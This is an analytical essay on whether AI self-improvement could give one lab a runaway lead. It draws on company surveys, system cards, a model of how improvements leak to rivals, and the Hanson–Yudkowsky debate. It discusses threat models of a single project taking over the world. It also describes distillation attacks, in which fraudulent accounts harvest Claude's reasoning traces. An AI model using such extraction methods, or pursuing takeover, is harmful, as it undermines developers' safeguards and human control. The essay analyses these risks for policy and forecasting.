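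Survey answers from OpenAI's researchers allow a rough estimate of how much coding agents raise research output. The researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their best agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Suppose that research output is a weighted product of computing power and labour (the σ = 1 case above, but with unequal weights). If either loss would exactly cancel the agents' benefit, computing power has a weight of about 59%, and the agents raise output by about 23%. This is weak evidence, because the researchers were answering hypothetical questions about their own teams. Still, 23% is a much smaller gain than an elevenfold increase in agent use might suggest.

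OpenAI also tracks the results of its research with an internal capability index. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's public index. The two indexes use different mixes of tests, so the comparison is rough. Even taken at face value, the difference would mean progress was about 17% faster, and computing power was also growing during that period.

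### GPT-6.2 Astra's rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to classify dangerous capabilities, has a separate category for AI self-improvement. On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that Sol does not. Astra is the first model at that level OpenAI has deployed externally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on his blog, thezvi.

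In the 2025 version of the framework, High meant that a model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The November update includes a survey question that closely matches this definition, and 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The rating therefore describes a large benefit to each researcher, but it doesn't imply a self-sustaining loop, which the 2025 framework placed under the next level, Critical.

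The card uses five tests for this category. Astra had to diagnose failed OpenAI experiments, write faster low-level code for an OpenAI chip, cut the training time of a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and do well on machine-learning competition problems. The training-time test comes closest to measuring software progress directly, and Mowshowitz calls the gain on it a huge jump. But a trick that speeds up a small training run may not work on a large one. Mowshowitz also points out that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's general capability index, even though only one crossed the threshold.

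### How outsiders read the evidence

People outside the AI companies have little evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which AI has to reproduce published research from the original code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't measure the speedup, and that doing so takes evidence from inside the companies.

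In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes an experiment that any user could repeat. He asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its computing environment. The AI did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for a better model, it tested various improvements. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it, as one would expect with so few chips. The experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the steps needed for self-improvement, but Conitzer thinks the public evidence leaves it unclear whether AI could design a successor better than itself.

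In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and author Naam (2026) makes the sceptics' most specific claim, that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale used here, his calculation puts the loop's present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, enough to speed up progress by 11% to 25% in the long run. Naam argues that capabilities aren't showing runaway acceleration and that just keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Cunningham and colleagues also judge the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" for an explosion.

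Chan and colleagues, who think the loop could overcome its frictions, emphasize what happens after automation. According to the GovAI summary, some experts think full automation could come within a few years, and OpenAI's systems "routinely" complete research tasks that would take staff days. The second claim is stronger than OpenAI's own evidence supports, since even in October its agents succeeded on their own at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

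Naam and Chan's group could still both be right, because the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work. If r is 1.2 and AI supplies 26% of the research labour, a figure borrowed from Anthropic, the loop's strength is about 0.31 (1.2 × 0.26). If labour accounts for only half of research output and the chips stay fixed, it falls to 0.16, inside Naam's range. With full automation, the same two calculations give 1.2 and 0.6. A loop as weak as the one Naam describes could therefore pass the threshold once AI did all the work, or the fixed supply of chips could keep it well below. The loop's present weakness is good evidence that no explosion is under way, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a laboratory that no longer needed human researchers. That depends mostly on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

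### Comparing one company's loop with another's

The gap widens only if the loops are strong enough to amplify an existing lead or the leader's loop is stronger than its rivals'. A given difference in strength matters more the closer the loops are to the threshold. Suppose again that efficiency would double every 10 months without AI's help. If the leader's loop has a strength of 0.2 and the follower's 0.1, their doubling times settle at 8 and 9 months, and the ratio of their efficiencies doubles only every six years. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.8, the doubling times are one and two months, and the ratio doubles every two months. A difference that hardly matters now could become decisive later, and outsiders would need quite precise measurements to notice it in time.

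The published figures can't be used to compare the strength of Anthropic's and OpenAI's self-improvement loops. Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. One company could score higher on both measures just because it delegates easier work or counts tasks differently. Faster progress wouldn't be enough to show a stronger loop either, since a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips.

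A convincing comparison would track at least two companies over the same period, apply the same tests to their internal models, and adjust for growth in staff and computing power. If both companies doubled their research effort and one got 1.4 doublings of software efficiency while the other got only one, the difference could reflect a stronger self-improvement loop. To find out whether AI caused it, each company could withdraw its best agents from randomly chosen teams for a few months and measure how much those teams slowed down. The difference would also have to persist when the rival used equally good agents, because a company that sells its agents lets rivals use them to speed up their own research.

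Some of this information could come from regulation. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and how they allocate research spending, and to place auditors inside them. OpenAI also supports a legal duty to track progress towards self-improvement. These reports would help to compare the loops only if companies had to use common definitions and include unreleased models.

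## Whether rivals get the leader's improvements

A company with a stronger self-improvement loop than its rivals will pull away only if the rivals can't get the improvements it produces. If its discoveries reach them quickly, they speed up too, and the intelligence explosion is spread across companies.

Yudkowsky approaches the question by asking why the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, given that knowledge helps people find more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge spreads between countries. When Yudkowsky was writing in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out.

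As hominid brains kept improving, chimpanzees fell further and further behind. Each improvement may have made the next one more valuable, but Yudkowsky points out that this feedback alone wouldn't have opened the gap. Practically no hominid genes spread to other primates, and if they had kept spreading, hominids would not have pulled far ahead.

But open borders alone weren't enough for China to grow quickly. Many poor countries have access to the same foreign knowledge but still grow slowly, because using it takes skills, capital and working institutions. Likewise, an AI developer that learns a rival's method needs chips and staff to use it.

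### Yudkowsky's two extremes

The seven-day lead in Yudkowsky's "extremely local" scenario depends on a whole set of conditions, and his "extremely global" scenario reverses them.

| Condition | Extremely local | Extremely global |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing of content | Designs differ so much that an AI learns more easily from a raw dataset than from another AI | AIs are similar enough to trade knowledge, code and algorithms |
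| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little of their research | Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it, so few stay secret |
| Number of projects | Few leading ones | Very many |
| Source of a project's gains | Mostly its own AI | Mostly the rest of the world |
| Returns | A late spike in the leader's capability multiplies its lead | Projects that fall behind earn higher returns, because they can import cheap knowledge |
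| Unity | One AI can spread over more hardware and still pursue one set of goals | Large AIs have to split into parts with their own goals |

Yudkowsky compares the secretive projects to hedge funds, which don't reveal how they trade. He contrasts them with Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and uses the proceeds to buy other people's books.

He warns that the conditions needn't occur together, and in today's industry they don't. There are few leading developers, and they guard their best methods, as in the local scenario. But their models now share a common format, which Yudkowsky didn't see in the AI of 2013. Any language model can train on text that another produces.

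Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because he expected very large returns on self-improvement. He put less weight on the incompatibility of different AI designs. Hanson had argued that successful techniques would reduce the variety of designs, and the history of chess programs seemed to support him. Progress sped up once programmers published their source code and could adopt each other's algorithms. Yudkowsky wrote that this evidence and Hanson's argument had moved him significantly towards taking the global scenario seriously.

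He still maintained that high enough returns lead to a local explosion whatever the other conditions are, as in his example of the five-second trick. But at Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r, with a first doubling of one month, the curve took about 18 months to go vertical, which is long enough for many of the leader's improvements to leak to rivals.

A distributed explosion could also leave many people out. Yudkowsky notes that nobody can install a new cognitive algorithm in a human brain, so humans might gain little from improvements that AIs trade freely among themselves. A laboratory that still relied on human researchers might also gain little.

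### Secrecy or sale

Hanson returned to the subject on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. A graph in the book shows one project's intelligence rising past that of a single well-equipped human and then past that of all humanity combined, with both human levels drawn as flat lines. From this, Hanson inferred that the project must be sharing nothing with the world and that everyone else's tools must have more or less stopped improving in the meantime.

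He accepted that better software makes it easier to write more software, but he objected that this feedback gives a project little advantage over rivals if it works nearly as well outside the project as inside. A project can isolate itself to stop others from building on its gains, but then it gives up the revenue that would help it grow. Software teams that find an improvement usually sell access to it and spend the money on their next project.

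Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this in a footnote to the five-second example. He argued that even if someone would pay a billion dollars for the trick within one second, its owner would do better to keep quiet for five seconds and take over the world. But five seconds is too short to spend the money on anything useful. The other argument assumes two years, which is long enough to turn a billion dollars into a lot of chips.

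Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* includes a version of this choice. An AI project needs hardware, which it has to buy, and software, which its own AI can design best. More of either brings diminishing returns if the other stays fixed. A project that put everything into private self-improvement would therefore eventually want money for hardware, and trade is one way to get it.

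AI companies partly avoid the dilemma by selling access to their models while keeping the models and the methods behind them on their own computers. But rivals can learn from every answer the companies sell.

### How much leakage it takes

A small model shows how leaks limit a lead. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the leakage rate it depends on. The leader's capability L grows at a rate gL. The follower's capability F grows at its own rate gF, and the follower also closes a share s of the gap each month by copying:

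dL/dt = gL · L

dF/dt = gF · F + s · (L − F)

The further behind the follower is, the more it has to copy. The gap widens until copying brings the follower's growth up to the leader's, and from then on the ratio of leader to follower stays at

1 + (gL − gF)/s

Suppose a leader and a follower start with equal capability. The leader would double its capability every three months (a monthly growth rate of 0.231), and the follower would double its capability every six months on its own (0.116).

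| Share of the gap closed each month | Ratio after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Settles near |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 16 | 1,024 | No limit |
| 1% | 3.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 10% | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A slow leak of improvements to rivals matters little in the first year but enormously after five, so a leader that needs its advantage only briefly can tolerate some leakage. If the leader and its rivals have equal growth rates, any leak eventually wipes out the head start.

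The revenue lost to secrecy matters here too. If the leader halved s from 0.1 to 0.05 by hiding its work, but the lost revenue slowed its doublings from every three months to every four, the ratio would still settle at 2.2. The leader would lose a good deal of progress without gaining any relative advantage.

The ceiling stays fixed only while the growth rates are constant. With s at 0.1 and the follower's own rate unchanged, the ratio approaches 6.8 if the leader doubles every month, about 30 if it doubles every week, and about 210 if it doubles every day. If the leader's growth rate keeps rising, the ceiling rises too, and the ratio never settles. This is how Yudkowsky's very high returns override the other conditions.

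But copying could speed up too, because a follower can also use its AI to reconstruct the leader's methods. When the leader goes from doubling every three months to doubling every month, s has to rise from 0.1 to 0.5 to keep the ratio at 2.2. I don't know of any evidence on whether AI helps copying more than it helps original research, and the answer could matter as much as r does.

### Published methods and open weights

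Reading published research is the easiest way for a rival to get the leader's improvements, but the leading companies publish little. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept their models proprietary and mostly opaque. Chinese developers reveal more. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that their published research shows excellent systems for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A reader of his article pointed out that Anthropic can learn from those publications too. Publication may therefore help widen the gap when followers publish and the leader doesn't.

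Chinese developers also release the weights of many of their models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, modify it and train it further. In autumn 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 on an index where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

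Open weights therefore let any newcomer start from Kimi's level, but a company already ahead of Kimi and close behind Anthropic gains much less. American developers use open models too. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including an older Kimi, to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model.

### Distillation

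Distillation lets rivals learn from a model even when its weights are secret. A developer sends a stronger model many requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most valuable answers include the reasoning the stronger model writes out before it replies, because the developer's model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax began targeting it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. So a rival can begin collecting data from a new model almost as soon as it is released, though it still has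 to train on that data.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Some details look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

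Lambert thinks distillation helps the Chinese laboratories but doubts it is crucial. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments that language models process), which could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, one of Olmo 3's training datasets had 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Training on another model's answers can also make a model worse, and it takes research to find out which answers help.

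Lambert's strongest point is that a model trained with reinforcement learning has to learn from its own attempts, so the follower must pay for the computing power to generate them and can't substitute another model's answers. The leader's model could still grade the attempts. DeepSeek did have Claude grade answers, but Lambert considers it extremely unlikely that this happened during a live training run.

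Rivals can also use the leader's model to do their own development work. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and refine its own software. This could become the more important kind of spillover as AI takes over research.

### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning transcripts between accounts, uses an automatic filter to block attempts to extract them, and bans, limits or charges persistent offenders.

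Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that they don't show whether the distillers have gone to other providers. Some apparently have, since The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. Others buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations with the models, which is much harder to stop. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques.

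Even a real 90% cut in distilled data could have a large or a small effect on the gap, depending on how much of the leakage comes from distillation. In the model with s at 0.1, if distillation supplies nine tenths of the leakage, as the agencies' language might suggest, the cut lowers s to 0.019 and raises the ceiling from 2.2 to 7.1. If distillation supplies only one tenth, the ceiling rises to 2.3. Both figures assume that the benefit to rivals falls in proportion to the data. It probably falls by less, since a distiller can keep the most useful requests and drop the rest. A tenth of Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would still be about as much as the Olmo 3 dataset.

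Chinese models' lag behind American ones may grow to about nine months, according to Tom's Hardware. But export controls on chips tightened at the same time, so we can't tell from the lag how much the defences contributed.

The defences do little to separate the leading American companies from one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have even been sharing information about distillation attempts, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. If their defences work, the most likely result is that a small group of companies moves ahead of the rest of the world together.

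Anthropic's experience also gives some idea of how much business a company loses through secrecy. The company says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Hanson would have predicted such a loss, but it is modest compared with the loss from refusing all outside customers.

### Staff moves and stolen weights

People who change employers take their knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that talent still moves between leading laboratories and between countries, and takes this as a sign that no all-out race is under way. In such a race, governments or companies might well try to stop this movement.

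Automation could reduce what rivals learn from a laboratory's employees, even if nobody restricts this channel. When AI agents run most of the experiments, each employee knows a smaller part of what the laboratory has learned. But one person can still take a decisive idea to a rival, and OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people, rather than AI, with the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

A rival that stole the leader's model weights would get the entire model at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot at present prevent theft by a state. People generally put the companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means protection against top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. They allow that this could change if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers.

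In the model above, a theft resets the ratio to 1. If the follower stole the leader's weights once a year and copied nothing else, the ratio would climb to 4 before each theft. A thief with fewer chips would gain less, because it could run fewer copies of the model. It would also lack the leader's training data and records of past experiments. But if the stolen model can do AI research, the thief gains research capacity as well as a product, and can start its own self-improvement loop.

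### If the leader stopped releasing its best models

A leader that wanted to close these channels could keep its best model for internal use. Lambert notes that frontier laboratories already have internal models that they use to generate training data. The channels would respond differently:

| Channel | Would it still carry the leader's newest advances? |
| --- | --- |
| Publication | Only if the leader chose to publish |
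| Open weights | No, though rivals could go on sharing their own models |
| Distillation and bought conversation logs | No, only what older, released models can do |
| Use of the leader's AI as a research tool | No, for the same reason |
| Staff moves | Yes |
| Theft of weights | Yes |

Suppose the leader sells only models that are six months old. If its capability doubles every three months, its internal model is four times as capable as the best model it sells, and rivals who distill the sold model perfectly are still behind by that factor. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 64. Holding models back therefore protects a lead more when progress is faster.

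Keeping models off the market for long would be expensive. Lambert expects no leading laboratory to stop selling access to its models any time soon, because those sales are a fundamental part of the business. A company with enough money or government funding would be freer to stop.

If a leader stopped releasing its models, rivals could still get its improvements by hiring its researchers or stealing its secrets. Any well-funded company can hire researchers, but few organisations other than states can defeat strong security. The leader might therefore pull away from other companies but not from a hostile government.

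## Whether intelligence is one design or many separate parts

How much a rival gains from hiring one researcher depends on what makes the leader's AI better. The advantage might come from one design idea that the researcher could explain to a new employer in an afternoon, or from thousands of small improvements that no one person knows in full. Robin Hanson's main objection to a runaway lead is that intelligence has many separate parts, which somebody has to improve one by one.

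### Hanson's objection

Hanson set out the objection at length in 2014, in his response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains and computers do most of these tasks by combining many modules, parts that each do one kind of job. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks therefore probably needs thousands of good modules.

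Improving software is also a very broad mental task. To innovate much faster than everyone else, a project would need much better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thought this was far more innovation than one project could produce, even one as large as the projects that built the first nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, far more people in the rest of the world are improving modules too, and they sell many of the results.

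Some made-up numbers show why this is a serious problem for a small project. Suppose a system has 1,000 modules and its intelligence is their average quality. A team makes ten of its modules twice as good and keeps them secret, which improves its system by 1%. Over the same period, the rest of the world makes 200 other modules twice as good and sells them to anyone. The team's system ends up 21% better than before, and everyone else's 20%.

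Hanson compares the idea of a runaway project to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. This person has heard that something powerful called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal, so they picture a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop, takes it to the town square, and demands that everyone obey him. Actual industry needed thousands of inventions, and it takes thousands of people in thousands of places to run. Hanson thinks a single project is equally unlikely to produce a superintelligence.

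A project could try to get around the problem by specialising in learning or innovation itself. Hanson doubted that there is much general theory of learning to discover, and expected the project would instead have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Programmers also try to write modules that work in many settings, so that one improvement helps in all of them. But this is hard, and much software work is rebuilding an old module for a slightly different setting.

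He allowed an exception for copying a whole human brain into a computer. All its modules would arrive together, and the gain could be sudden because an almost-working copy is of little use. So the objection depends on people having to build the modules piece by piece. A learning method that could produce thousands of modules by itself would be another exception, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone will find such a method.

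In *The Age of Em*, a book mostly about a future economy of copied brains, Hanson makes a denser version of the objection, with 15 numbered reasons. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Several of the reasons concern brains, which Hanson thinks are like cities and ecosystems, where having many capable details matters more than the overall plan. Others concern AI's record, which the next section covers.

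Hanson's last four reasons are that research is not vastly underfunded, that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. If he is wrong about these, a small team with a brilliant AI could achieve much more than its size suggests. Muehlhauser calls Hanson one of the most informed critics of a local explosion, but he also agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than he makes.

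### A few ideas that improve everything

Yudkowsky expected that powerful ideas about architecture, the overall design of a mind, were still undiscovered. He and Hanson debated this in person in 2011, and Hanson afterwards described the opposing view in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011).

On this view, one AI research team discovers such an idea and builds an AI around it. Human researchers can't use the idea to improve their own thinking, because their brains would have to be structured differently. The new AI therefore searches for more ideas of this kind more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even if those teams share their results. It finds one, rebuilds itself around it, and searches again. Eventually it is so good at thinking in general that it can start with almost no knowledge and, a few weeks later, know more than the rest of the world put together.

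On this view, an AI still needs an enormous amount of specific knowledge and skill to function in the world, but nobody has to build it in as Hanson's modules, because the AI learns it unaided.

In the example with 1,000 modules, an idea that makes every module 10% better is worth as much as doubling the quality of 100 of them. But three such ideas would make a leader only 33% better than an otherwise identical rival that had none, which is far short of a runaway lead. If each idea tripled the quality of every module, three of them would make the leader 27 times better. So even if general ideas exist, the size of the lead depends on how much each one improves quality and how many remain to be found.

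Chip speed and an AI's ability to edit its own code don't count as ideas of this kind because, as Hanson points out, every competing AI team has both.

### The evidence from human minds

Nobody could point to an undiscovered idea, so Yudkowsky argued mostly from human minds that one existed. His strongest evidence is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are very similar, yet humans dominate chimpanzees, so a small change in design seems to have had an enormous effect.

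Hanson attributes humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he says that a human without accumulated culture isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. Early humans became somewhat better at watching each other, imitating what they saw, and controlling their hands and voices. These improvements let them build up knowledge over generations. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but not enough to build up knowledge in this way.

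A small improvement in how well a species passes on techniques could greatly increase the number it accumulates. Suppose each generation discovers one new technique and keeps a fixed fraction of those the previous generation knew. The number of techniques eventually settles at 1/(1 − fraction), so a species that keeps half ends up with 2, one that keeps 90% ends up with 10, and one that keeps 99% ends up with 100. Slightly better imitation could raise the fraction from 90% to 99% without a new kind of brain.

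This explains the gap without any great architectural idea, but it doesn't rule out a runaway lead. AI research may have a similar threshold. If one laboratory's agents became slightly better at checking and reusing each other's work, their results might start to accumulate, and the laboratory could move ahead quickly. Hanson also notes that whatever changed in early humans didn't at first let them support a larger population, but only made their capacity to do so grow faster. Faster growth is what a leader needs, though, provided that its rivals can't acquire it too.

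Chimpanzees couldn't acquire what gave humans their advantage, but AI companies can hire each other's staff and study each other's products. This may be the best reason not to expect one company to take over as humans did.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't do the most demanding jobs either, and that there is no reason to think they lack some special brain architecture. Chimpanzees fail even at simple jobs they seem clever enough to do, because most animals refuse to take orders. Their inability to work as scientists is therefore weak evidence about the design of their brains.

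Yudkowsky also cited IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which looks like a sign of a single underlying ability. Hanson argues that separate modules would produce the same pattern if each task uses many of them. Suppose a mind has 100 modules whose qualities vary independently, and each task draws on a random 50. Any two tasks then share about 25 modules, and people's scores on them correlate at about 0.5.

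The explanation only works if tasks share many modules, though. If each task used only ten of the 100 modules, the correlation would fall to about 0.1. With heavy overlap, improving one module helps with half of all tasks, so the modules are less specialised than one might expect from Hanson's argument. He also mentions that some resource in brain chemistry could raise performance on everything. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably computing power, which a rival can buy.

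The invention of science sped up progress in many fields, so science might seem to be a general idea of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson answers that it required a large enough community of people in contact with each other, rather than any change to the brain, and that earlier attempts probably failed because they were too small. Such a method would not help a small, isolated team, but a company that runs a million AI researchers could be a large community by itself.

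Yudkowsky's other two points are weaker. He thought people's many reasoning errors left a lot of room for a better design. Hanson replied that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, that many biases are useful in social life, and that very smart AI will probably also have biases. Yudkowsky also noted that researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture. Hanson pointed out that these researchers were a small group, and that academics have little reason to spend years adding detail to a large system, because small changes to big projects are hard to publish.

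Hanson has a plausible alternative explanation for each item, which makes the evidence for great undiscovered ideas fairly weak, but he can't show that no such ideas exist. He bases his own expectation on tools in industry, education and business. He told AI Impacts that most of the value there lies in many specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones. He would be open to changing his mind if someone found important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, or examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

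### One general system or many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler applies the idea of separate parts to the whole AI industry. He describes general intelligence as a large collection of services, such as translation, speech recognition and engineering design. One of the services is the development of new services. Developers can automate the many tasks of AI research one after another, so AI can speed up its own progress without any single AI rewriting itself. Drexler thinks a self-transforming AI would be harder to build than these services and would add little to what they already provide.

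A world of services could still have a runaway leader, because one company might own most of the services. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson separates the size of innovations from the range of tasks that one system or supplier handles. Economists study that range as the "make or buy" question. A company tends to make things itself when they have to fit closely with its most important decisions or are hard to write contracts for. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. Hanson says this is why most scholars don't expect firms to become huge even without regulation.

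AI developers buy some of their improvements. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, where models practise navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. A supplier can usually sell the same product to more than one laboratory. But a new training method affects the entire model, and the company that owns it has good reason not to share it.

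Drexler's critics argue that one general system will eventually beat a collection of narrow ones. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, accepts that narrow services will come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he points out that in deep learning, a single system trained on a whole task has tended to do better than one that people assembled from parts. Another critic observes that if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to combine them.

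One of Drexler's own examples seems to support the critics. He says a translation system could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. He uses this to show that a system can know a great deal and still do only one job. But a chemistry service would need much of the same knowledge, and a developer wouldn't want to pay to develop it twice.

The industry's solution is the foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts cheaply to many tasks. This can make progress much lumpier. Suppose a company wants to automate 1,000 tasks. It can build a separate AI for each at $100 million, or train a general model for $50 billion and adapt it to each task for another $50 million. Both routes cost $100 billion. If a leader has spent $60 billion and a follower $45 billion, the first route gives them 600 and 450 automated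 tasks. The second gives the leader 200 and the follower none, because the follower has not yet spent enough to train the general model.

The gap in this example comes from spending, and the leader doesn't need an idea that the follower lacks. Once the follower spends another $5 billion, it has a general model too. Real models also become general gradually, so smaller ones can already do some of the tasks. Foundation models are therefore good evidence that one system can handle a very wide range of work, but poor evidence that a single discovery would let its owner pull away.

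They also haven't removed the need for specific improvements. Patel says that laboratories are still trying to build a whole set of skills into their models, and argues that this approach would be doomed if AI were close to learning the way humans do. Hanson similarly wrote in 2019 that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of internal structure and that more ambitious ones would need more. So far, AI seems to combine one large general component with many skills that people add separately.

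### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the long list of skills results from the wrong design. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack. In his view, developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and research.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The plan for the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. A person can take up industrial design without needing a new kind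 of brain, and Byrnes expects the same of future AI.

Hanson draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same facts. One of his 15 reasons is that humans are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors, as you would expect if evolution had given them a set of specialised modules. Both descriptions seem partly right. People can learn long division, but it takes years of schooling, and a pocket calculator is still faster and makes fewer mistakes.

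The human example also gives some support to Hanson's emphasis on knowledge. People with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so the design alone wasn't enough. A new AI would have an advantage over those early humans because it could read what people have already learned. Byrnes imagines a million fast copies of a brilliant mind that start out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency, spend a day reading and experimenting, and end up understanding it better than any human expert. This is plausible for subjects that can be learned from text and code, but much less so for new knowledge that requires slow physical experiments.

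If intelligence has a simple core, Byrnes expects the final stretch to superintelligence to be very short. He guesses that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new kind of AI does anything impressive. *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years, by his account. He thinks the stretch would last two years at most, and that training might need only about as much computing power as one consumer graphics card. He argues that this wouldn't require a self-improvement loop, because by the time such an AI could do excellent AI research, it would already be excellent at nearly everything else.

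One objection is that somebody would have found the idea by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he points out that people could have put wheels on suitcases long before they did. He also compares the problem to a hard mathematical conjecture, which may have a short, elegant proof that people have spent decades looking for.

His case also depends on the belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he states in the essay without arguing for it. In a July 2026 note, he says that to the extent that language models improve through a long series of small discoveries, he thinks this is because they depend on data and computing power, a dependence brain-like AI wouldn't share. If he is right, the pattern of small improvements that supports Hanson's view could end when the design changes. Nobody can check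 this until someone builds brain-like AI.

### Big ideas, small parts and secrecy

Even a correct account of intelligence wouldn't settle whether one project can pull away, because the answer also depends on what rivals can copy. Hanson's 2008 list of factors, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, included both lumpy design and leaks of information. Together they give four cases:

| | The finder keeps improvements secret | Others copy or buy them |
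| --- | --- | --- |
| A few architectural ideas | The finder can pull away at every task at once | Everyone advances in jumps, and chips and money matter more |
| Thousands of modules | The project with the most research capacity can pull away | Nobody gets far ahead |

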